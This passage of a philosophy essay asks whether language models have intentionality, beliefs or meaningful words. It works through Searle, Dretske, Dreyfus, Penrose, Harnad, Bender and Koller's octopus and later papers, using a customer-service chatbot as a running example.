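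Many people find it absurd to deny that Swampman believes it is raining when it asks for an umbrella. But even if Dretske is right to deny this, Swampman can drive, cook and argue as well as you can, so lacking the right history doesn't limit what it can do now. History still matters to how abilities arise, because lightning is very unlikely to produce a good sales agent. People and animals can usually do things because they have learned to, and on Dretske's view the same learning gives their states content. Ability and content therefore usually occur together, even though the content adds nothing to what the finished brain can do.

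This could also apply to machines. Dretske allowed that we might build a machine that acquired original intentionality by learning, although it couldn't have any when we first switched it on. In 1985 he had sided with Searle even about the most sophisticated computers of the day, but today's language models learn a great deal.

### Do language models have beliefs?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) checked language models against several theories of this kind, looking at the patterns of activity inside a model rather than the text it produces. According to one theory, a mind represents the world by having an inner structure that mirrors it, as a map does. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on GPT-3, an early model. Given examples that paired the names of reds with the numbers screens use to display them, GPT-3 could then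 match numbers with the names of blues. It seemed to know how blue is related to red, though it had learned only from text.

Other theories require inner states to affect what the system does, and Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which researchers altered such states and changed a model's output. They also argue that training satisfies theories like Millikan's, because it works as a selective process. They conclude that language models represent the world. But they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, since this would also require stable dispositions to act. A chatbot might represent that a customer is short of money without wanting to keep her as a customer.

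In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested something close to Dennett's criterion on nine models. In one of their three settings, a model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which the players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. It then answered sixteen questions about one suspect, including how likely that player was to be the werewolf, whether it would vote to eliminate them, and whether it would take a bet that wins two points if they are the werewolf and loses one if they aren't.

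If the model has a single belief about the suspect, one number *z* between 0 and 1 should account for all its answers. Smolin and Wilder assumed that for each yes-or-no question

logit Pr(yes) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*), with *b* greater than 0.

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and *a* and *b* are fixed for each question. The formula allows a model to say "yes" more readily to some questions than to others, but a stronger belief must always make "yes" more likely. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

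For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The weaker models were much less predictable. Their confidence threshold was often higher for taking a bet than for making a decision with identical stakes, an inconsistency that was largely absent from the strongest model.

The more capable models were also the ones it made most sense to describe as having beliefs, as Dennett and other critics of Searle would expect. But the questions all required one-off judgements about a single unknown fact, so we learn little from them about whether a model pursues anything over time. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Searle could do so, since the man in the room would give the same sixteen answers if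 he followed the same program by hand.

DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Chalmers avoids this dispute by talking about "quasi-beliefs". According to Congdon (2025) in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers stipulates that a quasi-belief is exactly what interpretivists call a belief, without claiming that this is what beliefs are. Quasi-beliefs are just as useful as beliefs to a company that only wants to predict what its chatbot will do.

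*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of treating machines as people, denies that there is strong evidence of genuine intentionality in language models. Jumbly Grindrod had used Millikan's theory to argue that the words a model produces are about things because the model produces them by exploiting a match between its inner states and the world. According to the survey, even if Grindrod is right, the words could have meaning without the model having any mental states.

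That seems correct about the words, since a parking sign can be about parking without having any thoughts. But Goldstein and Levinstein base their case on what happens inside the model, so the point doesn't answer them. To do that, the survey would have to show either that those inner states don't meet the conditions or that meeting them isn't enough.

### Could an equally capable machine lack intentionality?

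Suppose the chatbot keeps as many customers as the company's best human agent and writes just as tactfully to the woman whose husband has died. Could it do this without any intentionality?

A behaviourist would say that the chatbot cannot match the agent's behaviour without understanding, provided it would match the agent whatever customers wrote, including things nobody has written yet. Dennett would say much the same of a chatbot if attributing beliefs and desires to it let us predict its replies as well as we can predict the agent's.

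Functionalists think a chatbot could behave as if it understood without understanding, but only if it were organised differently inside from a system that does understand. It might, for instance, look up its replies in an enormous table. Functionalists can also explain why this difference should matter to a company that uses the chatbot. Any table that people could really build would have gaps, and sooner or later a customer would write something it didn't cover.

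On causal theories, whether the chatbot has thoughts about something depends on what its states are connected to. A missing connection is sometimes a practical problem too. If nothing links the chatbot to the customer's account, it may have no thoughts about her plan, and it can't tell her when the plan renews.

On Dretske's view, even two chatbots that are identical inside could differ in whether they have beliefs. One might have learned its job in the usual way, while the other got the same billions of numerical settings from a random-number generator, by a coincidence as unlikely as the one that creates Swampman. The second chatbot would have no beliefs about anybody, but customers would stay with it just as often.

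## The view that a lack of understanding must show in performance

On Searle's and Dretske's views, a machine could do whatever we do without having a thought about anything. Roger Penrose disagreed, arguing in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that a computer could not even properly imitate what a conscious brain does.

If Penrose is right, a customer will eventually write something that the company's chatbot handles badly because it doesn't understand her. Anyone who predicts this has to explain what the chatbot lacks and what kind of message it will therefore handle badly. These explanations differ a great deal, and some have little to do with intentionality.

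### Relevance and know-how

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, predicted failures of this kind long before the Chinese Room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote a report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", in 1965 and a longer critique, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. He attacked the assumption that people can write down what they understand as explicit rules.

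One of his examples was betting on horses. A programmer can tell a computer to consider each horse's age, jockey and past results. But a horse might be allergic to a weed beside the track, or its jockey might have quarrelled with the owner that morning, and occasionally something like this decides the race. The programmer could add allergies and quarrels to the list, but the list of things that might matter is endless, and most of them don't matter on most days. A rule for picking out the facts that matter today would need another rule for when to apply it, and so on.

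Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they don't start with a list of facts. Their bodies, needs and years of practice already make some things in a situation stand out as important. They know what to do as they know how to ride a bicycle, usually without being able to explain it. A program has none of this background, so he expected programs to do well at noughts and crosses, where the rules settle what matters, and badly at riddles or at translating everyday language. He would have expected trouble with the widowed customer too. She might mention in one message that her husband died in March, that the account is in his name, that it renews on Friday and that she can't find the password. For the program to reply well, someone would have had to foresee what a decent reply to that combination of facts would be.

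Turing had already answered a similar argument in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", from laws of behaviour, such as the laws that govern a driver's nerves and muscles. Perhaps nobody can write a complete set of rules of conduct for drivers, but drivers may still obey laws of behaviour, and a machine could too. This seems a good reply to Dreyfus's regress. Training adjusted billions of numbers in today's language models until they became good at continuing text, including text by and about widows, without anyone writing rules about bereavement.

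Chess illustrates another way around the problem. Dreyfus noticed that good players "zero in" on a promising part of the board before they count out any moves, and he doubted that a program that mostly counted would play well. The computer Deep Blue had nothing like a grandmaster's sense of which parts of the board were relevant, but it made up for this by examining about 200 million positions a second, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

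Dreyfus had a further argument, which doesn't depend on rules. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart considered neural networks, which learn from examples. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network that has read a thousand complaints might sort them by length instead of by how upset the customer was. They argued that to generalise as we do, a network might have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a body like ours. The obvious reply is that our needs and emotions affect what we write, so a network might learn what matters to us from our writing without anything mattering to it. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone how much a network can learn this way.

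### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

Penrose was much more precise about where a machine would fail. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can check. For any formal system, *F*, that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence, *G*(*F*), which amounts to "*F* cannot prove this sentence". If *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove *G*(*F*), so *G*(*F*) is true.

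The philosopher J. R. Lucas had used the theorem against mechanical theories of the mind in 1961. Penrose's version in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work goes roughly like this:

- Suppose that some program *F* produces exactly the arithmetical truths that human mathematicians are able to recognise.
- Mathematicians can see that their own methods are sound, so they can see that *F* is consistent.
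- So they can see that *G*(*F*) is true.
- But *F* cannot produce *G*(*F*).
- So no program produces exactly what mathematicians can recognise.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians have an insight that no computation can provide. He attributed this insight to physical processes in the brain that computers cannot simulate, and he thought these processes also made us conscious.

The argument's weak point is its claim that mathematicians can see that *F* is consistent. Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that we can see only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G*(*F*) is true. A system strong enough for Gödel's theorem can normally prove this conditional too. It can't prove its own consistency, but if *F* is as complicated as a brain, we may have no way to establish its consistency either, so a mathematician might be running *F* without being able to recognise it.

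Turing made a different objection in the 1940s. The theorem applies to machines that never make mistakes, and human mathematicians make them. It doesn't stop a program that sometimes jumps to conclusions from announcing that *G*(*F*) is true. Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, adds that knowing is not the same as proving, so a truth that a system can't prove may still be knowable. Penrose would agree, since he thinks we know such truths, but the point counts against him if machines can also have good grounds for believing something without proof. Mathematicians are confident that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, partly because computers have checked an enormous number of cases without finding an exception. A machine could be confident for the same reason.

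Penrose later tried to do without the claim that we could recognise *F*. He imagined a mathematician who supposes that she is *F*. She is certain that her reasoning is sound, so she infers that *F* is sound, and that it remains sound with this supposition added. She then accepts the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, which that system can't prove, although it is meant to contain all her reasoning. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem is her certainty that she is sound. Any reasoner who is certain of this ends up in contradiction, whether or not she is a computer. Giving up the certainty seems much easier than concluding that brains do something no computer could imitate.

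### The pen-pal and the photograph

Stevan Harnad argues in *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001) that conversation draws on more than words. He imagines that you have a pen-pal who is a computer. You send it a photo and ask what it thinks of the blue object in the picture. A machine that can only take in and produce text could not answer.

*The Annotation Game* describes other questions that could expose a lack of understanding in a computer that has been given only words. You could ask whether the moon is visible tonight, or about something that happened in the world this morning. You could also ask about the practical details of seeing and handling things, where Harnad suspected that even its purely verbal answers would break down. He doubted that more words could prepare the computer in advance for all such questions.

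Harnad's argument draws on what he called, in 1990, the symbol grounding problem. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) recounts his comparison with someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary. Every symbol she looks up leads only to more symbols. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from a connection with things outside the system. For him, that connection is the ability to detect, identify and handle the things the symbols stand for.

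He distinguished the usual verbal test, which he called T2, from a robotic test, T3, in which the machine must also deal with objects as people do. In both, the machine must keep performing for a lifetime. He suspected that a machine would need T3 abilities to pass even T2, but his argument never depended on this. In 2001 he wrote that either no program alone could pass a lifelong T2, or any program that did pass would have no mind. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* he had accepted Searle's point that a mindless symbol-manipulator could pass the verbal test undetected.

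In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits that he, like everyone else, didn't expect ChatGPT to do so well from text alone. One of his guesses about how it manages is that language at such a huge scale has regularities that partly make up for the missing contact with things. He still denies that ChatGPT understands anything, partly because he thinks it feels like something to understand a sentence. But he adds that it isn't clear why a machine would need to feel anything in order to do all that we can do. So on Harnad's view, ChatGPT lacks feeling, but we can't predict any failure from that.

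In *Peeking behind the screen*, the cognitive scientist Robert French made the bolder claim that only something that had a body essentially like ours and had lived as we do could pass a rigorous verbal test. His questions included how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. People answer by drawing on associations they have picked up over the years without noticing. But French took this as a reason not to use the test to measure intelligence, and he seems right. A very clever visitor from another planet would presumably fail the cereal question, and we wouldn't conclude that she understood nothing.

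A simpler way to handle the photograph is to add a camera. Harnad grants this, though he says a computer with sensors is no longer just a computer. He and Searle disagree about whether a robot with cameras could understand, but neither has reason to expect that it couldn't handle the photograph.

### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story to make a similar argument about language models. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps into the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself.

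At first, A chats about her day, and O successfully replies with the sort of thing B used to send. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it works for him. O doesn't know what rope or coconuts are, so it can't build anything. But B often encouraged A when she talked about her projects, so O might answer "Cool idea, great job!" and go undetected. A takes this as a sensible response because she supplies the meaning herself.

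One day an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller say that O fails here because it would have to connect the words with actual sticks and bears, and then think of something new. A would discover that she hadn't been talking to B if the bear didn't eat her first. They gave a similar message to the language model GPT-2, which generated the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!"

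Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, which is usually about something outside language. They argued that a system that learns only from the form of expressions cannot learn this relation. O is such a system, and they thought a language model that learns only from text is one too.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the things it picks out. We understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine can exist. We would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one that grew wings and flew the letter to its destination, although we have never thought about such stamps. Piantadosi and Hill say this is because we know how stamps relate to letters, payment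 and delivery. On this theory, a concept gets its meaning mostly from its role among other concepts, and a system could learn much of that role from text, because people with those concepts wrote the text.

They compare this with working out a theory of gravity from records of the moon's movements. Their most striking example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold had never been shown a zinc ion, but it often leaves room for one in exactly the right place and arranges the protein around the gap. It had inferred some chemistry that was not explicit in its data.

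The octopus might make similar inferences. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials, invites students to work out how. O can feel the tides, so it might notice that certain words turn up when the tide is high. It might also notice that the messages change after dark, and progress from words for tides to words for the moon and physics. Countless theories would fit the messages equally well, so O would have to prefer the simpler ones, as scientists do.

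Other critics question whether language models are really in O's position. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that the texts the models learn from are not mere forms, because people who understood the words wrote them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence from embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words or images. Embeddings that models learned separately, from different kinds of data, often have similar structures, so researchers can match one set to another. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that some philosophers answer Bender and Koller by appealing to structural correspondences. An example would be a match between how GPT-3 relates blue to red and how the colors are actually related.

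These replies don't show that O could save A. Piantadosi and Hill agree that O couldn't recognize a coconut. But O could give A useful advice without seeing the sticks if it knew that people can sharpen sticks or wave them about, and that bears sometimes back away from noise. If A and B never discussed any of this, O had no way to learn it. A language model may have read thousands of pages about bears, so the story gives us little reason to expect the model to fail as O does.

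### A world without stable patterns

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the most sweeping claim, that it is mathematically impossible to build a machine with the general intelligence of a human being. They argue for it in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), and restate the argument and defend it against objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

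Landgrebe and Smith begin by claiming that computers can only run mathematical models. Human beings, and the societies and natural surroundings they live in, are complex systems in the technical sense that they evolve, depend on context, and never settle into a fixed range of possible states. Science can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour of these systems, including human conversation and our ability to adapt to new situations.

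The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if averaging over one long history gives the same result as averaging over all the histories that were possible. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that isn't from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a game, a fair coin decides whether your money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because

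½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05.

But a single player who keeps going will win about half the time, and her money is typically multiplied in each round by

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949.

She loses about 5 per cent a round. Almost every player ends up with next to nothing, although the average goes on rising.

Similarly, training gives a model a low average error on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees that it will do well on new examples only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that in human life new examples never do. So they predict that machines will be unable to cope with word sequences absent from their training material, whereas a human brain can respond adequately to something new without preparation. They had earlier made this argument about dialogue in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), where they thought machines could master it only in highly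 restricted contexts. A call to cancel a subscription might be one of those, but it would no longer be restricted if the customer started talking about her husband.

Some critics reply that the brain is a physical system and that a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the simulation would need the right equations and the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, and they are surely right that nobody will obtain these. They are also right that although a neural network can approximate almost any fixed function, training may not find the one we want.

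A machine can perform tasks that brains perform without simulating a brain, just as engineers built jets without a complete model of a sparrow. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith compare a computer's partial imitation of the mind to a weather forecast. A forecast is often good enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, and a partial model of customers may be good enough to help a business retain them.

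The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a machine will fail, either. A human sales agent has also learned from past customers, and nothing guarantees that she will handle the next one well. Landgrebe and Smith say our brains cope anyway, and as materialists, they don't think anything non-physical helps. On their view, then, at least one physical system copes without an adequate model of the world, and we need a reason to think no machine could. Non-ergodicity can't be the reason by itself, because Peters's game is non-ergodic and a few lines of code can predict how it ends. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the game is too simple to represent real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends entirely on their claim that nobody will ever model such systems well enough, which is a forecast about science and engineering. They accept that flaws in the tests of today's models don't prove this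 forecast.

### Lacking information and lacking aboutness

Suppose the octopus had left the cable alone and A's plea had reached B. He understands every word, but he grew up in a city, knows nothing about bears, and can't think of anything to do with two sticks. His understanding doesn't give A the information she needs. An old leaflet about bear safety might help her more, although a leaflet understands nothing and its sentences have only derived intentionality.

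In a more ordinary example, Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. When he used the word "elm" he was still talking about elms, because he had learned the word from a community in which other people can tell the difference. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as the prevailing view in the philosophy of language. If it is right, Putnam's thoughts were about elms even though he couldn't have done a task that required telling them from beeches.

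A system could also conceivably have all the information it needs and still lack aboutness. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) changes Bender and Koller's story so that the castaways never notice that they have stopped talking to each other. In this version, the octopus answers everything as well as B would, but its messages have no meaning of their own because it attaches none to them.

The words of Bender and Koller's O aren't about bears, perhaps because it has had no contact with them, and its advice is no good because it knows nothing about fighting them off. To find out whether the missing aboutness does any harm, we can imagine giving O the information in a way that even Searle would say adds no understanding, such as through a library about bears or a camera. Searle's man in the robot could receive the text and images as symbols and still not know what any of them meant. But if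 the program used those symbols well, A would get her weapon.

Harnad's pen-pal can comment on the blue object once it has a camera, and Deep Blue could search for good moves without seeing which ones mattered. These systems lacked a sense or a method. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that language models get round the symbol grounding problem, without solving it, by working with text that people have already connected to the world. On this account, their words have only the meaning we give them, but the models can still use what we wrote.

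Some philosophers will object that we can't neatly separate having information about the world from having states that are about it. On causal theories of content, a camera that gives a machine information about bears may also help make its states be about bears. This is a fair objection to Searle, but it doesn't show that aboutness improves the machine's advice. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm because low pressure causes both, but holding the needle still wouldn't prevent the storm. Similarly, missing aboutness might be a good sign that a machine will fail without being the cause of the failure, because both result from a lack of contact with the world.

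Penrose's argument is different because, if it worked, no computer could have the ability, even with a library or a camera. But this would be a limit on computation, and Gödel's theorem doesn't concern whether a system's states are about anything. In 1939 Turing described an imaginary machine with an "oracle" that correctly answers questions no program can settle. With the right oracle, such a machine could outdo any program at arithmetic, and Turing's description doesn't require the oracle to understand the questions.

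In their argument from complex systems, Landgrebe and Smith don't blame the failures on missing intentionality either. They think that machines will never have a will or consciousness, and that the reason is the same as for the failures: nobody can model these things mathematically. If they are right, a machine that can't handle the widow's message will also have no will. But giving it a will wouldn't give it the model it needs to answer her.

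The argument about needs that Dreyfus made with his brother comes closest to succeeding. Information about what matters to people may not fully replace having things matter to you. A human agent who would feel dreadful about upsetting a widow has a reason to stop and think when a message seems odd, even if she has never read one like it. The chatbot has only what it got from training. Its engineers could train it to slow down when a message is unusual, or to pass the message to a colleague, and this might work just as well. If every such substitute fell short in unforeseen situations, we would have some reason to think that a machine needs concerns of its own.

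## The view that without intentionality a system performs no actions

Suppose a chatbot replies to every customer as well as the best human agent would. Some philosophers would still say that it has never answered anybody, because they think only a being with thoughts can answer, promise or play a game. No performance test could prove them wrong, because they aren't predicting that the chatbot will perform badly. But we can ask whether anyone who deals with the chatbot has a reason to care whether it really answers them.

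### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5. According to *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, some people consoled themselves with the thought that the match was no more interesting than a contest between a pole-vaulter and a helicopter. Searle went further in a 1999 review of a book by Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, denying that Deep Blue had played chess.

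Searle wrote that Kasparov was "quite literally, playing chess". He was studying the board, planning his strategy, and no doubt thinking now and then about earlier matches and what it would mean to lose. Nothing like this happened inside Deep Blue. It followed possible sequences of moves, typically to a depth of twelve, and gave each final position a number, which was low if, for example, it had lost its queen. IBM's experts claimed that these numbers depended on about 8,000 factors. Deep Blue then selected the symbol for whichever move led to the highest number. The programmers used the symbols to stand for chess pieces and moves, but could have used the same ones for baseball plays or dance steps. Searle also imagined a Chess Room, a version of the Chinese Room in which the man wins at chess without knowing the game.

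Searle was willing to assume that computers would do everything Kurzweil expected of them. He allowed that, in a metaphorical sense, Deep Blue was more intelligent at chess than Kasparov because it could produce better results. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes him applying the same distinction to motives in 2014, when he wrote that computers have "no autonomy, and no agency".

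Searle thought the real competition in Kasparov's match with Deep Blue was between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers. He seems right about who deserved the credit, but his view is less helpful for explaining why a particular pawn moved. None of the engineers could have beaten Kasparov, and they had to wait for Deep Blue's moves. Kasparov also lost the match regardless of whether Deep Blue counts as having played against him.

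Someone who enjoys chess as a contest between two minds has a reason to care whether Deep Blue really plays, but someone who only wants to know the best move does not. Similarly, a helicopter doesn't pole-vault, and athletes could fairly complain if somebody entered one in the Olympics, but people trapped behind a high wall won't mind how it gets them over.

### Does a computer even compute?

Searle also denied that Deep Blue was literally computing. He distinguished observer-independent features of the world, such as the mass of a mountain, from observer-relative ones, which exist only because conscious beings treat things in certain ways. A dollar bill has its chemical properties whatever anyone thinks, but it is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one.

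He put a machine's computation in the second group. In his view, Searle was really adding when he worked out that 2 + 2 = 4, but when his pocket calculator did so, the only thing really happening in it was a series of electrical changes that people interpret as addition. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), a blog post about his later version of this argument, objects that this seems like a quibble about words, and suggests that nobody would care what we called a machine that could argue with us about whether it was intelligent.

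Searle accepted in his 1992 book that, on his view, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a popular word processor of the time, and that a big enough wall would be running every other program too. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements will match a program's steps, if we label the movements in the right way.

David Chalmers and others have replied that running a program takes more than a series of states that matches the program's steps. The states must also be connected so that a different input would have led to the right different output. If a customer clicks "yearly" instead of "monthly", the company's computer goes into different states and displays a different price. A wall's state changes don't support such counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened. We can choose labels to fit what the wall's molecules did this morning, but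 the labels don't cover what the molecules would have done if someone had pressed another key.

As the philosopher John Preston explains, Searle quickly allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude walls, probably by adding conditions about causes. But he thought a deeper problem would remain, because nothing is a symbol unless somebody treats it as one. Electronic gates support his point. Some gates output a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. Such a gate computes "and" if we take high voltage to mean "true", but "or" if we take it to mean "false", and nothing in the gate's physics determines which reading we should use.

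However, we can't read the gate in any way we like. The philosopher Luciano Floridi made a similar point about information in a letter to The New York Review of Books, after Searle reviewed a book of his in 2014. He wrote that whether something is food depends partly on who will eat it, but that sand is never food. What the gate computes may likewise depend partly on us and partly on how it is wired.

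If Searle is right that computation is observer-relative, this doesn't limit what computers can bring about. The gate will switch on the same lamp however we interpret it. Searle himself contrasted two technologies that Kurzweil had treated as similar. Researchers had used strands of DNA to plot a route that never took a salesman through the same city twice, but the strands stood for cities only because people interpreted them that way. Implants that treat Parkinson's disease have a real effect on the brain, whatever anyone thinks about them. The chatbot's calculations may be like the DNA, but its effect on the customer is real like the implant's, since she does read the message and decide to stay.

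### Words that nobody means

The chatbot produces sentences, and it is tempting to think that a sentence has a meaning whoever or whatever produces it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. They argue as follows:

- Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kinds of intentions.
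- Language models cannot plausibly have these intentions.
- So the words that language models produce have no meaning.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, a woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. On their interpretation, what she said is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that it is false, because she meant the animal. If so, her intention helps determine what she said, even though none of her listeners interpreted her that way.

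Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman might be wearing the glasses, and either might own them. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, only the speaker's intention can determine whom each pronoun refers to, so if a language model with no intentions produced these sentences, there would be no fact about whom the pronouns referred to.

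They extend the argument to words that don't seem ambiguous. Any word is only a sound or some marks that could have had a different meaning. Conventions give it its meaning, but they differ between places. "There is something in the boot" might be about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada, so the speaker must somehow connect her words with one set of conventions. She needn't do this consciously. Her intention can be implicit, which means roughly that her concept of a car's boot led her to use the word.

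Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even implicit intentions. A model breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and gives each token a number. The token for "bat" gets the same number whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat. The model then learns to predict which token comes next. They say that if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

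This part of their argument is weaker than the part about Sita. A model does start with the same numbers for every "bat", but it then adjusts them to fit the surrounding words. By the time it produces its next word, its internal state for "bat" differs between the story about caves and the cricket report, and the difference affects what it writes. This begins to resemble the implicit concepts that Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to Sita. They can reply that these numbers could still be interpreted in endless ways, but so could patterns of firing in Sita's brain, considered in isolation. We need to know what connects her brain states to bats, and why it couldn't also connect the model's states to them.

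Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, people learn things from chatbots, which neither of them denies. They adapt an example from Hilary Putnam in which an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like a sentence. A reader, Sita, might take the trail as a sentence about a bat, although she knows the ant wasn't saying anything. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. They call the result "ersatz" meaning, and they think we give it to chatbots' words too. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it replies that a bat can, you take "bat" to mean the animal because that reading makes the reply relevant and is more likely to teach you something.

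This describes what readers do, but it doesn't explain why the pretence works so well with chatbots. If the ant's trail read "A bat is stuck in the window", Sita would have no reason to go and look. The chatbot's reply about mammals is much better evidence, because training has made its replies resemble what people write, and most of what people write about bats and flying is true. A thermometer asserts nothing, but it is good evidence about the temperature for a similar reason. So a customer can learn when her plan renews from words that mean nothing, as long as those words reliably depend on the date in her account.

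### Borrowed meanings

Many philosophers think that words already have their meanings before a chatbot uses them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy first reads about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano on an unreliable webpage, which credits him with proving the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her claim is false, but it is still about Peano because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. Putnam could similarly talk about elms without being able to recognise one.

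Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can pick up a name in the same way. The model learns from words people have used to talk about things, and this history may be enough for its own words to refer to those things.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke wrote that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he wouldn't be talking about the emperor when he used it. To do that, he would have to intend to use the name as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't describe it. They admit they can't prove that models have it, but they don't think anyone has shown that models can't have it.

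Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drop the requirement of an intention. On their account, a machine's word refers to whatever was the main cause of the information the machine associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a chatbot might then be unable to give a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If most of what it learned about the name in training came from the boxer Muhammad Ali, its use of the name would refer to Ali. This is a problem for an account that considers only training. But Cappelen and Dever might avoid it by also counting the conversation and the customer's records, which contain plenty of information about the customer.

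Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, although the photocopier didn't mean anything by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the copy is meaningful, but only because a photocopier preserves what Carson wrote, whereas a language model produces new text. They imagine a community whose sentences look exactly like English ones but mean very different things. A model trained on this community's writing would end up with the same parameters as a model trained on ours, so they conclude that meaning makes no difference to what a model produces.

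Lucy's case suggests that meanings can be borrowed anyway. If the same webpage had come from a community that used "Peano" for somebody else, she would have said the same words to her teacher, but they would have been about the other man. People who believe in borrowed meanings can therefore accept that the two models would be identical inside. Neither side expects the chatbot's next sentence to be different, so the dispute couldn't help a company decide which chatbot to buy.

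### Asserting, promising and lying

Even if the chatbot's words mean what they would mean in an agent's message, the chatbot may not have told anyone anything. A parrot that has learned to say "The shop is closed" hasn't asserted that the shop is closed, even if the words have their usual meaning.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, explains what language models lack without relying on a theory of consciousness. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who compares asserting something to making a move in a game where the players keep score. If you tell me that the plan renews on Friday, you commit yourself to that being true. I can ask how you know, and trust you less if you were wrong. Fenoglio argues that people use a language model's words in this game without the model becoming a player. People decide whether its words are correct and are accountable for what happens when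 someone relies on them.

He thinks a more capable model would be no closer to making assertions, because commitment depends on having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you. Testing a system on its own couldn't show that it had this position, just as testing a woman's knowledge of law couldn't show that she was a judge. She can't sentence anyone unless she has been appointed, however much law she knows.

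Promising seems to work in a similar way. When the chatbot writes, "I promise that next month will be free", the customer wants someone to be answerable if she is billed anyway. The company can be answerable, and she may not care whether the chatbot can. Experiments can measure how far such sentences change people's minds, whether or not anybody has really promised.

Lying is more complicated because it also depends on what the speaker believes. Those who think that language models have beliefs and can make assertions can allow that a model might lie. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a model has no beliefs and can't make assertions, so it can't tell the truth or make a mistake either. The customer can still be misled. If managers set up the chatbot to give her the wrong cancellation date, they have deceived her, as they would have by printing the wrong date on a form. But if the chatbot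 produces the wrong date and nobody intended or noticed it, perhaps nobody has lied to her, although she is just as badly off.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

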